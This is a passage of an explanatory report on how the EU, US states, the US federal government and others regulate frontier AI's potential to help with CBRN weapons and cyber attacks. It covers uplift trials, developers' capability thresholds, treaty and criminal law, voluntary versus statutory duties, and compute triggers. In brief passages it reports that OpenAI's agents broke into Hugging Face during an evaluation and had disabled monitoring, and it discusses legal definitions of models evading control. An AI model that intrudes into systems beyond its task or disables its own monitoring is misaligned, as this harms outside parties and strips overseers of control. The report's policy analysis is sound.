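# How governments deal with AI-enabled biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons

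## The four dangers and the law that existed before AI

Advanced AI models can explain science, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most of this work is useful, but some of it could help a person make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or attack computer systems at scale. By December 2026, governments had responded to this risk in very different ways. The European Union and the states of New York and Illinois have passed laws that put duties on the companies that build the models. The United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers. The US federal government has used executive orders, export controls and voluntary accords. China supervises developers directly, South Korea has a statute, and Japan relies mostly on guidance. How much these measures add depends on how large the danger is and what the law already forbade.

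Officials usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The AI systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, though each law sets the threshold differently. Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with an AI model than with the other means available. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, similarly says that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, uplifts novices if they perform better with it than with internet resources alone.

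### How a model could matter to each weapon

The worry about biological weapons is that AI could supply missing knowledge and help with troubleshooting. Published science contains a great deal of information, but written protocols leave out much of what makes them work. Laboratory workers learn the rest, which biologists call tacit knowledge, through practice or from colleagues. A model that answers follow-up questions and suggests why an experiment failed could provide some of the help a colleague would. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* describes the danger as reduced friction, because planning and troubleshooting become easier, faster and cheaper. Honest researchers benefit in the same way, which is why people in the field call the technology dual-use.

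Besides chatbots, biological AI tools that produce DNA and RNA sequences also matter here. *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research institute RAND, discusses these tools and mentions an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Such tools are probably more useful to a trained biologist than to a beginner, who would not know what to do with the output.

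Homeland Security News Wire points out that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. The reported cases concern people. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the developer Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". That wording does not establish that the scientists were developing weapons.

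Anyone trying to make chemical weapons faces much the same problem of knowledge and troubleshooting, but also has to obtain ingredients that many governments control and survive working with them.

Nuclear weapons differ in that the main obstacle to building one is getting fissile material, the substance that sustains the chain reaction, which takes large industrial plants to produce. The basic physics has been public for decades, but governments keep the details of working designs secret. A chatbot might help someone reconstruct those details or speed up the engineering in a state's weapons programme, but it would probably be of little help to a small group without fissile material. Governments can therefore contain most of the risk by securing the material, whatever information AI models provide.

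An AI model can carry out a cyber attack itself. A person with perfect instructions for a biological weapon still has to do laboratory work, but a cyber attack consists of code and commands, which a model with access to a computer can write and run. OpenAI's top cyber threshold therefore covers a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems "without human intervention". The company says its GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September 2026.

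### A laboratory trial of biological uplift

Most claims about biological uplift rest on written tests, which cannot settle whether a person could do the laboratory work. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to measure that directly in a randomised controlled trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

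Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety rules and a short course on using chatbots. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

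The team's preregistered main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did no better, but nine successes among 153 people are weak evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it.

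The rest of the data suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences reached statistical significance among all participants. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned as their main test. They estimated that AI raises the chance of success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A post-hoc estimate deserves less trust than a planned one, and this interval includes both no effect and a slight reduction in success.

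A lack of hand skills may partly explain why the models did not help more. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that such skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users. However, the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, Homeland Security News Wire reports. Even if chatbots may never teach hand skills, the null result is less reassuring about future models because developers work to remove such errors from each new generation.

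So the trial measured how much mid-2025 models help beginners, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case at the frontier. Its results do not show how much a 2026 model would add, or what a trained biologist could do with one. The trial also did not involve models that operate laboratory equipment, a use that developers have begun to examine. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. The work was also easier than a real project would be, because participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps separately instead of joining them into one process.

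Results on written tasks were very different. Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without models on written biosecurity tasks. According to Scale Labs, a partner in the study, novices with AI consistently beat those limited to internet search and exceeded trained experts on several benchmarks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two preprints of February 2026 the most rigorous attempts yet to measure this risk empirically. A cautious reading of the written and laboratory results together is that by 2025 models had closed much of the gap between novices and experts in answering questions, but rather little of the gap in doing the work.

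### What developers found in their own models

Developers have to decide on each release without waiting for such trials. The larger ones keep written thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test each new model against them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model counts as High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and as Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Anthropic's scale is similar, with CB-1 for help with existing weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

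By these measures, the leading models of 2026 fell between the two thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High but not Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the same finding for the two models OpenAI released in November, and tentatively doubts that either should be rated Critical. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections. The company was less sure about its strongest models. In June it called the CB-2 judgement on Claude Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

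All of these are self-assessments, and they involve more judgement than the labels suggest. OpenAI calls its High rating a precaution. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four tests for that level, two of which may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change the conclusion. OpenAI has no separate tests for the chemical threshold. It uses the biological results instead, because biological threats are potentially more severe.

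The scores also depend on how refusals are counted. A model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer, so OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% before this adjustment and 90% after it, with the threshold at 80%. A later version for approved life-science organisations, GPT-Rosalind-6, helps show how much the adjustment overstates ability, because it has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) but refuses less. It scored 78.3% on these questions before any adjustment and 85% after, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The model could therefore answer many of the questions that Astra had refused, though its unadjusted score was still just below the threshold.

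Outsiders check some of this work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but not a distinct step change in biology. The testers also found that an early variant, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused one class of dangerous request, and OpenAI supplied a corrected variant after they reported it. But SecureBio could find the fault only because OpenAI chose to give it access. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's CB-2 judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1, points out that the judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. A company can also change its own thresholds. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, records that Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold during 2026, from a model that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing to one that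 could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic described the change as a clarification.

### Treaties, Resolution 1540 and the criminal law

The law on these weapons predates AI models by decades and does not mention them. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins except in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals on the same principle and adds an inspectorate in The Hague, which the biological treaty lacks. Both treaties define a weapon by its purpose, and not only by a list, so their bans also cover new substances designed by AI models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 instead divides its members into two groups. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get nuclear weapons. All other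 members promise not to make or acquire them and accept international inspection of their nuclear material.

These are promises between states. To reach private groups, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, which binds all UN members. They must have and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from attempting, assisting or financing any of these acts. They must also control related materials, equipment and technology, including through export controls.

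No comparable treaty bans cyber weapons. The closest is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, whose members agree to make it a crime to break into a computer system, intercept or damage data, or disrupt a computer's operation. China and Russia are not members. The convention also covers people who make or sell hacking tools, but only if they intend the tool to be used for such offences and it is designed or adapted primarily for them, whereas a frontier model is designed primarily for other uses.

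National criminal law follows the same pattern. US federal law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological or chemical weapon. It also makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the pupil does. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act goes somewhat further and covers a supplier who believes that a tool is likely to be used in a hacking offence.

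Suppose a person uses a commercial model to get past an obstacle in making a weapon. The person has committed a serious crime, and if the person's government never made that a crime, it has broken its obligations. The developer has probably broken none of these rules, because a company that sells a general assistant to millions of people neither intends nor knows of this one customer's plan. Neither the treaties nor the weapons offences required it to test the model before release, guard the weights against theft or report a test that went badly. Export controls bind companies directly, but they govern who may receive an item and don't require its maker to examine it. Victims might sue for negligence or over a defective product, but only after the harm, and they would have to prove that it would not have happened without the model.

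A rule that depends on what a developer knows may even give it a weak reason not to test its model for dangerous capabilities, since a company that never tests faces less risk of criminal liability than one that finds such capabilities and sells the model anyway. The hacking offences also require a person who intends to break in. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026, it was not obvious who that person would be.

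## What makes a duty statutory and a commitment voluntary

A government that wants developers to test their models, guard the weights and report bad results can require it or ask for it.

A statutory duty is an obligation that legislation imposes, either directly or through rules made by an official it empowers. It binds a company whether or not the company agrees, and a public body or a court can enforce it. It may require as little as an email every three months. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or government chose to make and can withdraw without breaching a statutory duty. It remains voluntary however detailed or sincere it is, even if a company spends heavily to keep it for years.

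So the label alone tells us little about how much a measure does. Six questions bring out the rest, and they apply equally to a statute, an order and a promise:

1. Whom does it bind? It may be one company, everyone who signed, or every developer above some size.
2. What triggers it? Common triggers are the amount of computing used in training, a test result, a release or an accident.
3. What must the company do?
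4. Who checks? It could be the company itself, an auditor it pays, a government laboratory or nobody.
5. What does a breach cost?
6. Who can end the obligation, and how quickly?

### What a law can demand of a developer

The mildest legal requirement is that a developer publish a plan describing how it tests its models and what it will do if one turns out to be dangerous. The developer chooses the content, so even a weak plan satisfies the law.

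If the law requires a developer to follow its plan, it is unlawful for the developer to depart from it. But the developer still writes the plan, so how much the duty constrains the developer depends largely on how easily it can change the plan.

A duty to reach a safe result requires the company to achieve an outcome, such as keeping the risk of mass casualties acceptably low, whatever its plan contains. Compliance is hard to judge because someone has to measure that risk. Even the eight-week laboratory trial with novices left it unclear how much AI helped them, and a regulator would often have weaker evidence.

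Under a duty to obtain permission, the developer may not release the model until an authority agrees. Governments already require this for new medicines. Uncertainty then counts against the developer, because a model that nobody can assess stays unreleased. Under the other duties, the company acts and the state has to catch any breach. Requiring permission delays many harmless models, and the authority needs staff who can judge them. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, President Trump stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out.

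### Orders, contracts and codes

Several common instruments fall between a statute and a voluntary commitment. One is the executive order, an instruction from the US president to the executive branch. It can bind companies only if a statute gives the president power over them, and many orders do not try to. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order places no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. Executive Order 14409 likewise assigns tasks to agencies and makes participation voluntary for developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

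A testing contract binds the parties that signed it to the extent that its wording creates obligations. The US standards agency NIST, for instance, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not include all frontier companies or provide for public transparency about the tests. A member of the public generally cannot sue over a contract between other people, so the parties can let it lapse if they both want to.

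In the European Union, a provider may sign a code of practice and follow it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The duties apply whether or not a provider signs, and a provider that leaves the code has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

### How a promise can acquire legal force

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also break the law if the promise misled someone. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces it. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argued on this basis that the FTC could enforce the safety commitments AI companies made to the White House in July 2023.

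The argument is plausible, but deception law fits weapons awkwardly. In comments on the accuracy of AI systems, the International Center for Law & Economics explains that liability ordinarily requires a material statement, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. "Material" roughly means important to the customer's decision. Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft letters may never have heard of its maker's policy on biological weapons, and most of the people a weapon would kill are not customers.

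American officials are now trying the approach anyway. A senior FTC official confirmed in September 2026 that the agency was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency then subpoenaed documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing material, which a deception case would compare with those documents.

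Eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer-protection laws in October. Most of their allegations concern children and vulnerable users, but they also accuse the company of misleading people about its safety testing. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict the development of self-improving models until further safeguards exist. If a judge agreed, the suit would create something close to a permission requirement that no legislature had passed.

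California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the most relevant suit in November, over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. His second claim, public nuisance, concerns the danger that the testing created for outsiders and does not depend on any promise. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, so the size of the fine will depend on how the court counts violations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public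 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the complaint.

Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Arnold & Porter warn that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company's departure from its public commitment amounts to a material misrepresentation. To be material, the commitment must have mattered to people who buy shares, as it may well have if the company's value depends on its reputation for safety or on avoiding a scandal.

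Negligence law requires a company to meet a standard of care, which is the set of precautions a court expects from a reasonable company in the same position. If most developers promise to test for biological risk, a court may treat testing as normal practice and expect it even from a developer that made no promise. Lawyers at both firms expect voluntary frameworks to gain legal force in this way. Arnold & Porter adds that customers and government buyers may copy the commitments into contracts, which would bind suppliers directly.

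All this gives promises more weight than the word "voluntary" suggests, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note from another law firm, advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". Publishing safety problems voluntarily carries a similar risk. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that had published nothing would have given him less evidence, though staying silent is not safer where a statute requires companies to report.

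### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 is hard to classify as either law or promise. He told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI companies, relying on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law. The Act lets a president demand information from any person, for purposes that include studying whether American industry can support national defence. Companies therefore had to report whether they agreed or not, which made the duty statutory by the definition above.

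*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) placed a reporting duty on companies that developed or intended to develop a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make CBRN weapons or enabling powerful cyber attacks. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards. Because capabilities are hard to know in advance, the order also set an interim trigger based on computing, which applied the duty to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

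Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, who owned the model weights, and how the weights were protected against theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until NIST issued guidance, they had to report the results of any such tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a few other dangers. Companies did not have to pass a test or hold back a model that had failed one.

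Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required companies to notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it promised to keep their answers confidential. Because the Act concerns the industrial base and not public safety in general, much of the proposal explains why the makers of military equipment need reliable AI models.

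President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the White House told Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). Executive Order 14148 revoked 78 presidential orders and memoranda in all, according to the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14236* (2025). The revocation did not need a vote in Congress or a request from the companies. The proposed rule does not seem to have become final by then. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove, because an agency normally has to give notice and invite comments before it repeals one.

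The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could restore the duty about as quickly, as long as Congress keeps the relevant powers in force. The order stood for nearly 15 months, and companies first had to report under it in January 2024, about a year before it ended. Because the president alone could end a duty that rested on an act of Congress, the question of who can end an obligation has to be considered separately from its legal basis.

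### One promise under each legal form

Suppose a developer announces that it will not release a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon unless safeguards are in place. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others signed a similar pledge at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, which could lead them to stop work on models they cannot make safe, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. A year after its announcement, the developer's own tests show that its new model gives serious help. The safeguards need three more months and a competitor is about to launch, so the company decides to release the model without them.

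If a company's promise is only a statement on its website, the company can edit the page and release its model anyway. Some staff and customers may leave, but nobody can stop the release. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Under deception law, the FTC or a state attorney general may have a case if the company releases the model while its old promise is still published, though the two sides would argue at length about what "serious help" and "safeguards" mean. The case mostly disappears if the company first announces clearly that the policy has changed, because deception law punishes a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, and the company can remove the mismatch by changing what it says. Securities law is much the same, except that the company has to correct what it told investors.

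Negligence law probably gives no one a claim on the day of release. If someone later uses the model in an attack, the victims can cite the company's abandoned promise as evidence that it knew which precautions were reasonable. They still have to prove that the attack would not have harmed them without the model.

Under a testing contract, government testers might have found the problem themselves and could urge the company to wait, but they could not delay the release unless the contract allowed it. An executive order addressed only to agencies would not constrain the company, although the government might stop buying its products. A reporting duty like the one in Executive Order 14110 would require the company to disclose the bad result to the Commerce Department, but the company could then release the model.

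If a statute requires a company only to publish a plan, the company can drop a promise in it almost as easily as a voluntary one, by publishing a new plan without it. If the statute also requires the company to follow its plan, the company must change the plan before a release that would break the promise, or face a penalty. The legislature can make changing the plan harder, for instance by requiring public reasons or a waiting period.

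If the law requires a company to reach a safe result, the company must keep the risk down even if it deletes its promise or leaves an official code that contains it. The regulator can act if it can show that the safeguards were inadequate. If the law requires permission, the company can't release the model until the authority agrees, even if it has withdrawn its promise. An early release is unlawful even if no one gets hurt.

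Under most of these forms, the company can less noticeably keep the promise but raise the threshold for what counts as "serious help". Developers can reword such definitions themselves, as Anthropic did with its CB-2 threshold. Any duty that depends on the developer's own definition of danger has this weakness, whether or not it is in a statute.

### The argument for a statute

The usual argument for legislation is that a pathogen made with an AI model's help would mostly infect people who never bought the model and had no say in how its maker tested it. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore accept more risk than the public would.

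Courts already make companies pay for harm to outsiders, and California's nuisance claim is an attempt to do that before a disaster. The threat of having to pay deters a company only up to the value of its assets, and the damage from a serious pandemic would exceed the assets of any developer. A fine after the event would also do little for the people who had died.

A better objection is that a statute may produce paperwork instead of safety, because companies can hire people to write impressive documents while the engineers carry on as before. This is a real problem for duties to publish a plan, and I don't think it has a complete answer. The documents do at least let an inspector or an employee compare the plan with what the company does, and if there is also a duty to follow the plan, departing from it breaks the law. A duty to reach a safe result would remove much of the paperwork, if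 regulators could measure the result.

The developer in the example may sincerely want to wait three months, but it expects to lose customers to a rival that does not. A voluntary promise to wait worsens this disadvantage for a company that keeps it, while a law that binds both companies removes most of it.

That only works for rivals within the law's reach, and development may move abroad. Legislators can reduce this problem by regulating where models are sold instead of where they are developed, since few large companies would give up American or European customers. Commerce's proposed rule also covered the foreign branches of American companies. Neither method does much about a foreign developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, so a national statute may slow domestic companies while the dangerous capability arrives from elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how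 far behind the foreign models are, because even a delay of several months gives time to prepare defences.

Finally, companies can withdraw promises, and they are most likely to do so when keeping them becomes expensive, which is also when the public most needs them kept. Critics reply that the freedom to change commitments is useful, since law is slow and thresholds become outdated. When the Commerce Department published its proposal in September 2024, it judged that the computing threshold was above the level reached by all or virtually all models in use, but nobody could be sure that it would still separate dangerous models from harmless ones two years later.

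A legislature can fix the duty in statute and let an agency update the technical thresholds. President Biden's executive order required the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly, and within a year the department had proposed raising the network speed criterion for computing clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. But an official who can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it just as quickly. It seems sensible to leave the thresholds to an agency but put the duty and the penalties in the statute, where a new president cannot remove them alone. Congress or a parliament could still repeal them, but only by a public vote.

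## How laws define the danger and which models they cover

A law that puts duties on AI developers has to describe the harm it aims to prevent and identify the companies that must act. Nobody can tell from outside how dangerous a model is, so legislators usually identify the companies by a proxy, such as the computing power used to train a model. As a result, a model may pose the risk that a law describes but not be covered because its developer used too little computing power to train it.

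The main definitions compare as follows:

| | Dangers named | Harm figure | Link between model and harm | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | CBRN and cyber | None | The model significantly lowers the barriers to an attack or increases its impact | Above 10^25 operations, or high capability |
| New York and Illinois | CBRN, and cyber attacks that no human supervises | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Material contribution | Above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
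| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | CBRN and cyber | None | The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts, or enables powerful cyber attacks | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber only | None | None stated | Classified test of cyber capability |

### Systemic risk in the European Union

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the systemic risk of general-purpose AI (GPAI) without mentioning weapons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) reprints the definition. A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The impact can come from a model's wide reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights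 or society as a whole.

The Act mentions these weapons in its preamble, whose recitals help courts interpret the law but create no duties. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, lists ways in which models could make it easier to develop, acquire or use CBRN weapons, or to find and exploit software flaws. Developers that follow the code of practice must always assess four risks, as the American research centre CSET explains: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. A model poses a CBRN risk under the code if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do, and the code covers accidents as well as attacks. The same two tests apply to cyber offence, which concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks.

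This is close to the idea of uplift, and it sets no numerical threshold for harm, so a developer can't argue that an attack falls below a legal limit because it would probably kill only 40 people. However, the developer also can't be sure what "significantly" means until the Commission or a court interprets it.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A model that gives serious help with a pathogen in 2026 will give the same help in 2030, when it may be far behind the frontier. The European Commission partly deals with this problem by also counting other models "that have an equivalent impact". The Illinois General Assembly also considered the problem in a bill separate from the state's new law, which contained a proposed finding that models behind the frontier may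 one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Catastrophic risk in New York and Illinois

The two states define the danger in almost identical words, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the figures in the table. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

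1. It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyber attack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first item covers help to a human attacker, but the second does not. If a gang directs a model step by step through an attack that shuts down a country's payment system, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does, because humans supervise the model throughout. Legislators may have wanted to avoid blaming developers for every criminal who uses a coding assistant. But misuse by people is a large part of the cyber danger, and the EU code covers it.

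Neither law's list of definitions includes "materially contribute". The phrase probably requires less than the negligence rule, which requires showing that the harm would not have happened without the model, since several causes can each contribute materially to one disaster. No court has interpreted the phrase in these laws, which both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

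Older descriptions of New York's RAISE Act may be out of date. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to the National Law Review, the first version used the term "critical harm" and expressly covered models produced by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The new definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation. New York and California now define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026).

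### Danger in the two executive orders

The definition in Executive Order 14110 set no casualty or damage figure. Its CBRN example concerned non-experts, while Europe's code refers to malicious actors of any skill level.

Executive Order 14409 is much narrower. Section 3, published in the Federal Register as part of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to assess "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. A model that could design a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define the term and that agencies had until 1 August 2026 to do so. It warns that narrow criteria could leave gaps even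 if every developer took part.

### Counting the computation in a training run

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one multiplication or addition of two numbers that may have decimal places. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, the EU threshold for training a model. Ten thousand such chips would need less than 12 days at full speed, or about 116 days to reach 10^26, the threshold in New York, Illinois and South Korea.

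Engineers commonly estimate a model's training computation by multiplying three numbers:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more for each one.

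Take a model with 200 billion parameters that its developer trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Union presumes that this model has high-impact capabilities because its training used well over 10^25 operations. The model does not count as a frontier model in New York or Illinois, and it is also below South Korea's threshold. The developer would have to train the same model on more than 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

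The EU counts cumulative computation, including later training, and both states add the computation used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This can take a lot of computation without adding much new text, so the formula undercounts it. The model in the example would cross the American threshold after another 7.6 × 10^25 operations of this kind, a little over three times the computation used in its original training.

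The formula can also overestimate training computation when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large ones do. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens, and the model has a trillion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token. Multiplying by the full trillion gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above every threshold. Training takes only about 4.8 × 10^24, which is below all of them except the old order's biological figure. An official who knows only a model's advertised size could misjudge whether the law covers it.

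### Revenue and capability

New York and Illinois use revenue to divide developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations into two groups. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, but only a large frontier developer has to publish a safety plan and follow it. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the duty through a small subsidiary.

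Revenue is a poor measure of a model's danger, though it is a fair measure of whether a company can afford compliance staff. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would face only the lighter duties, even if its model were the most capable in the world. The first version of New York's law used a test more closely tied to the model, because it applied only where the computing also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU trigger has no revenue condition.

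The EU AI Act uses a capability test as well as a computation threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's current text, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and is therefore classified as posing systemic risk. A model below that threshold is classified the same way if technical evaluations show that it has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk.

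### Four boundary cases

In the first example, a small company trains a model only on genetic sequences. The model has 10 billion parameters and is trained on 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^23 operations. It can help a trained biologist redesign a virus. Of the rules in the table, only the biological trigger in Executive Order 14110 would have covered it.

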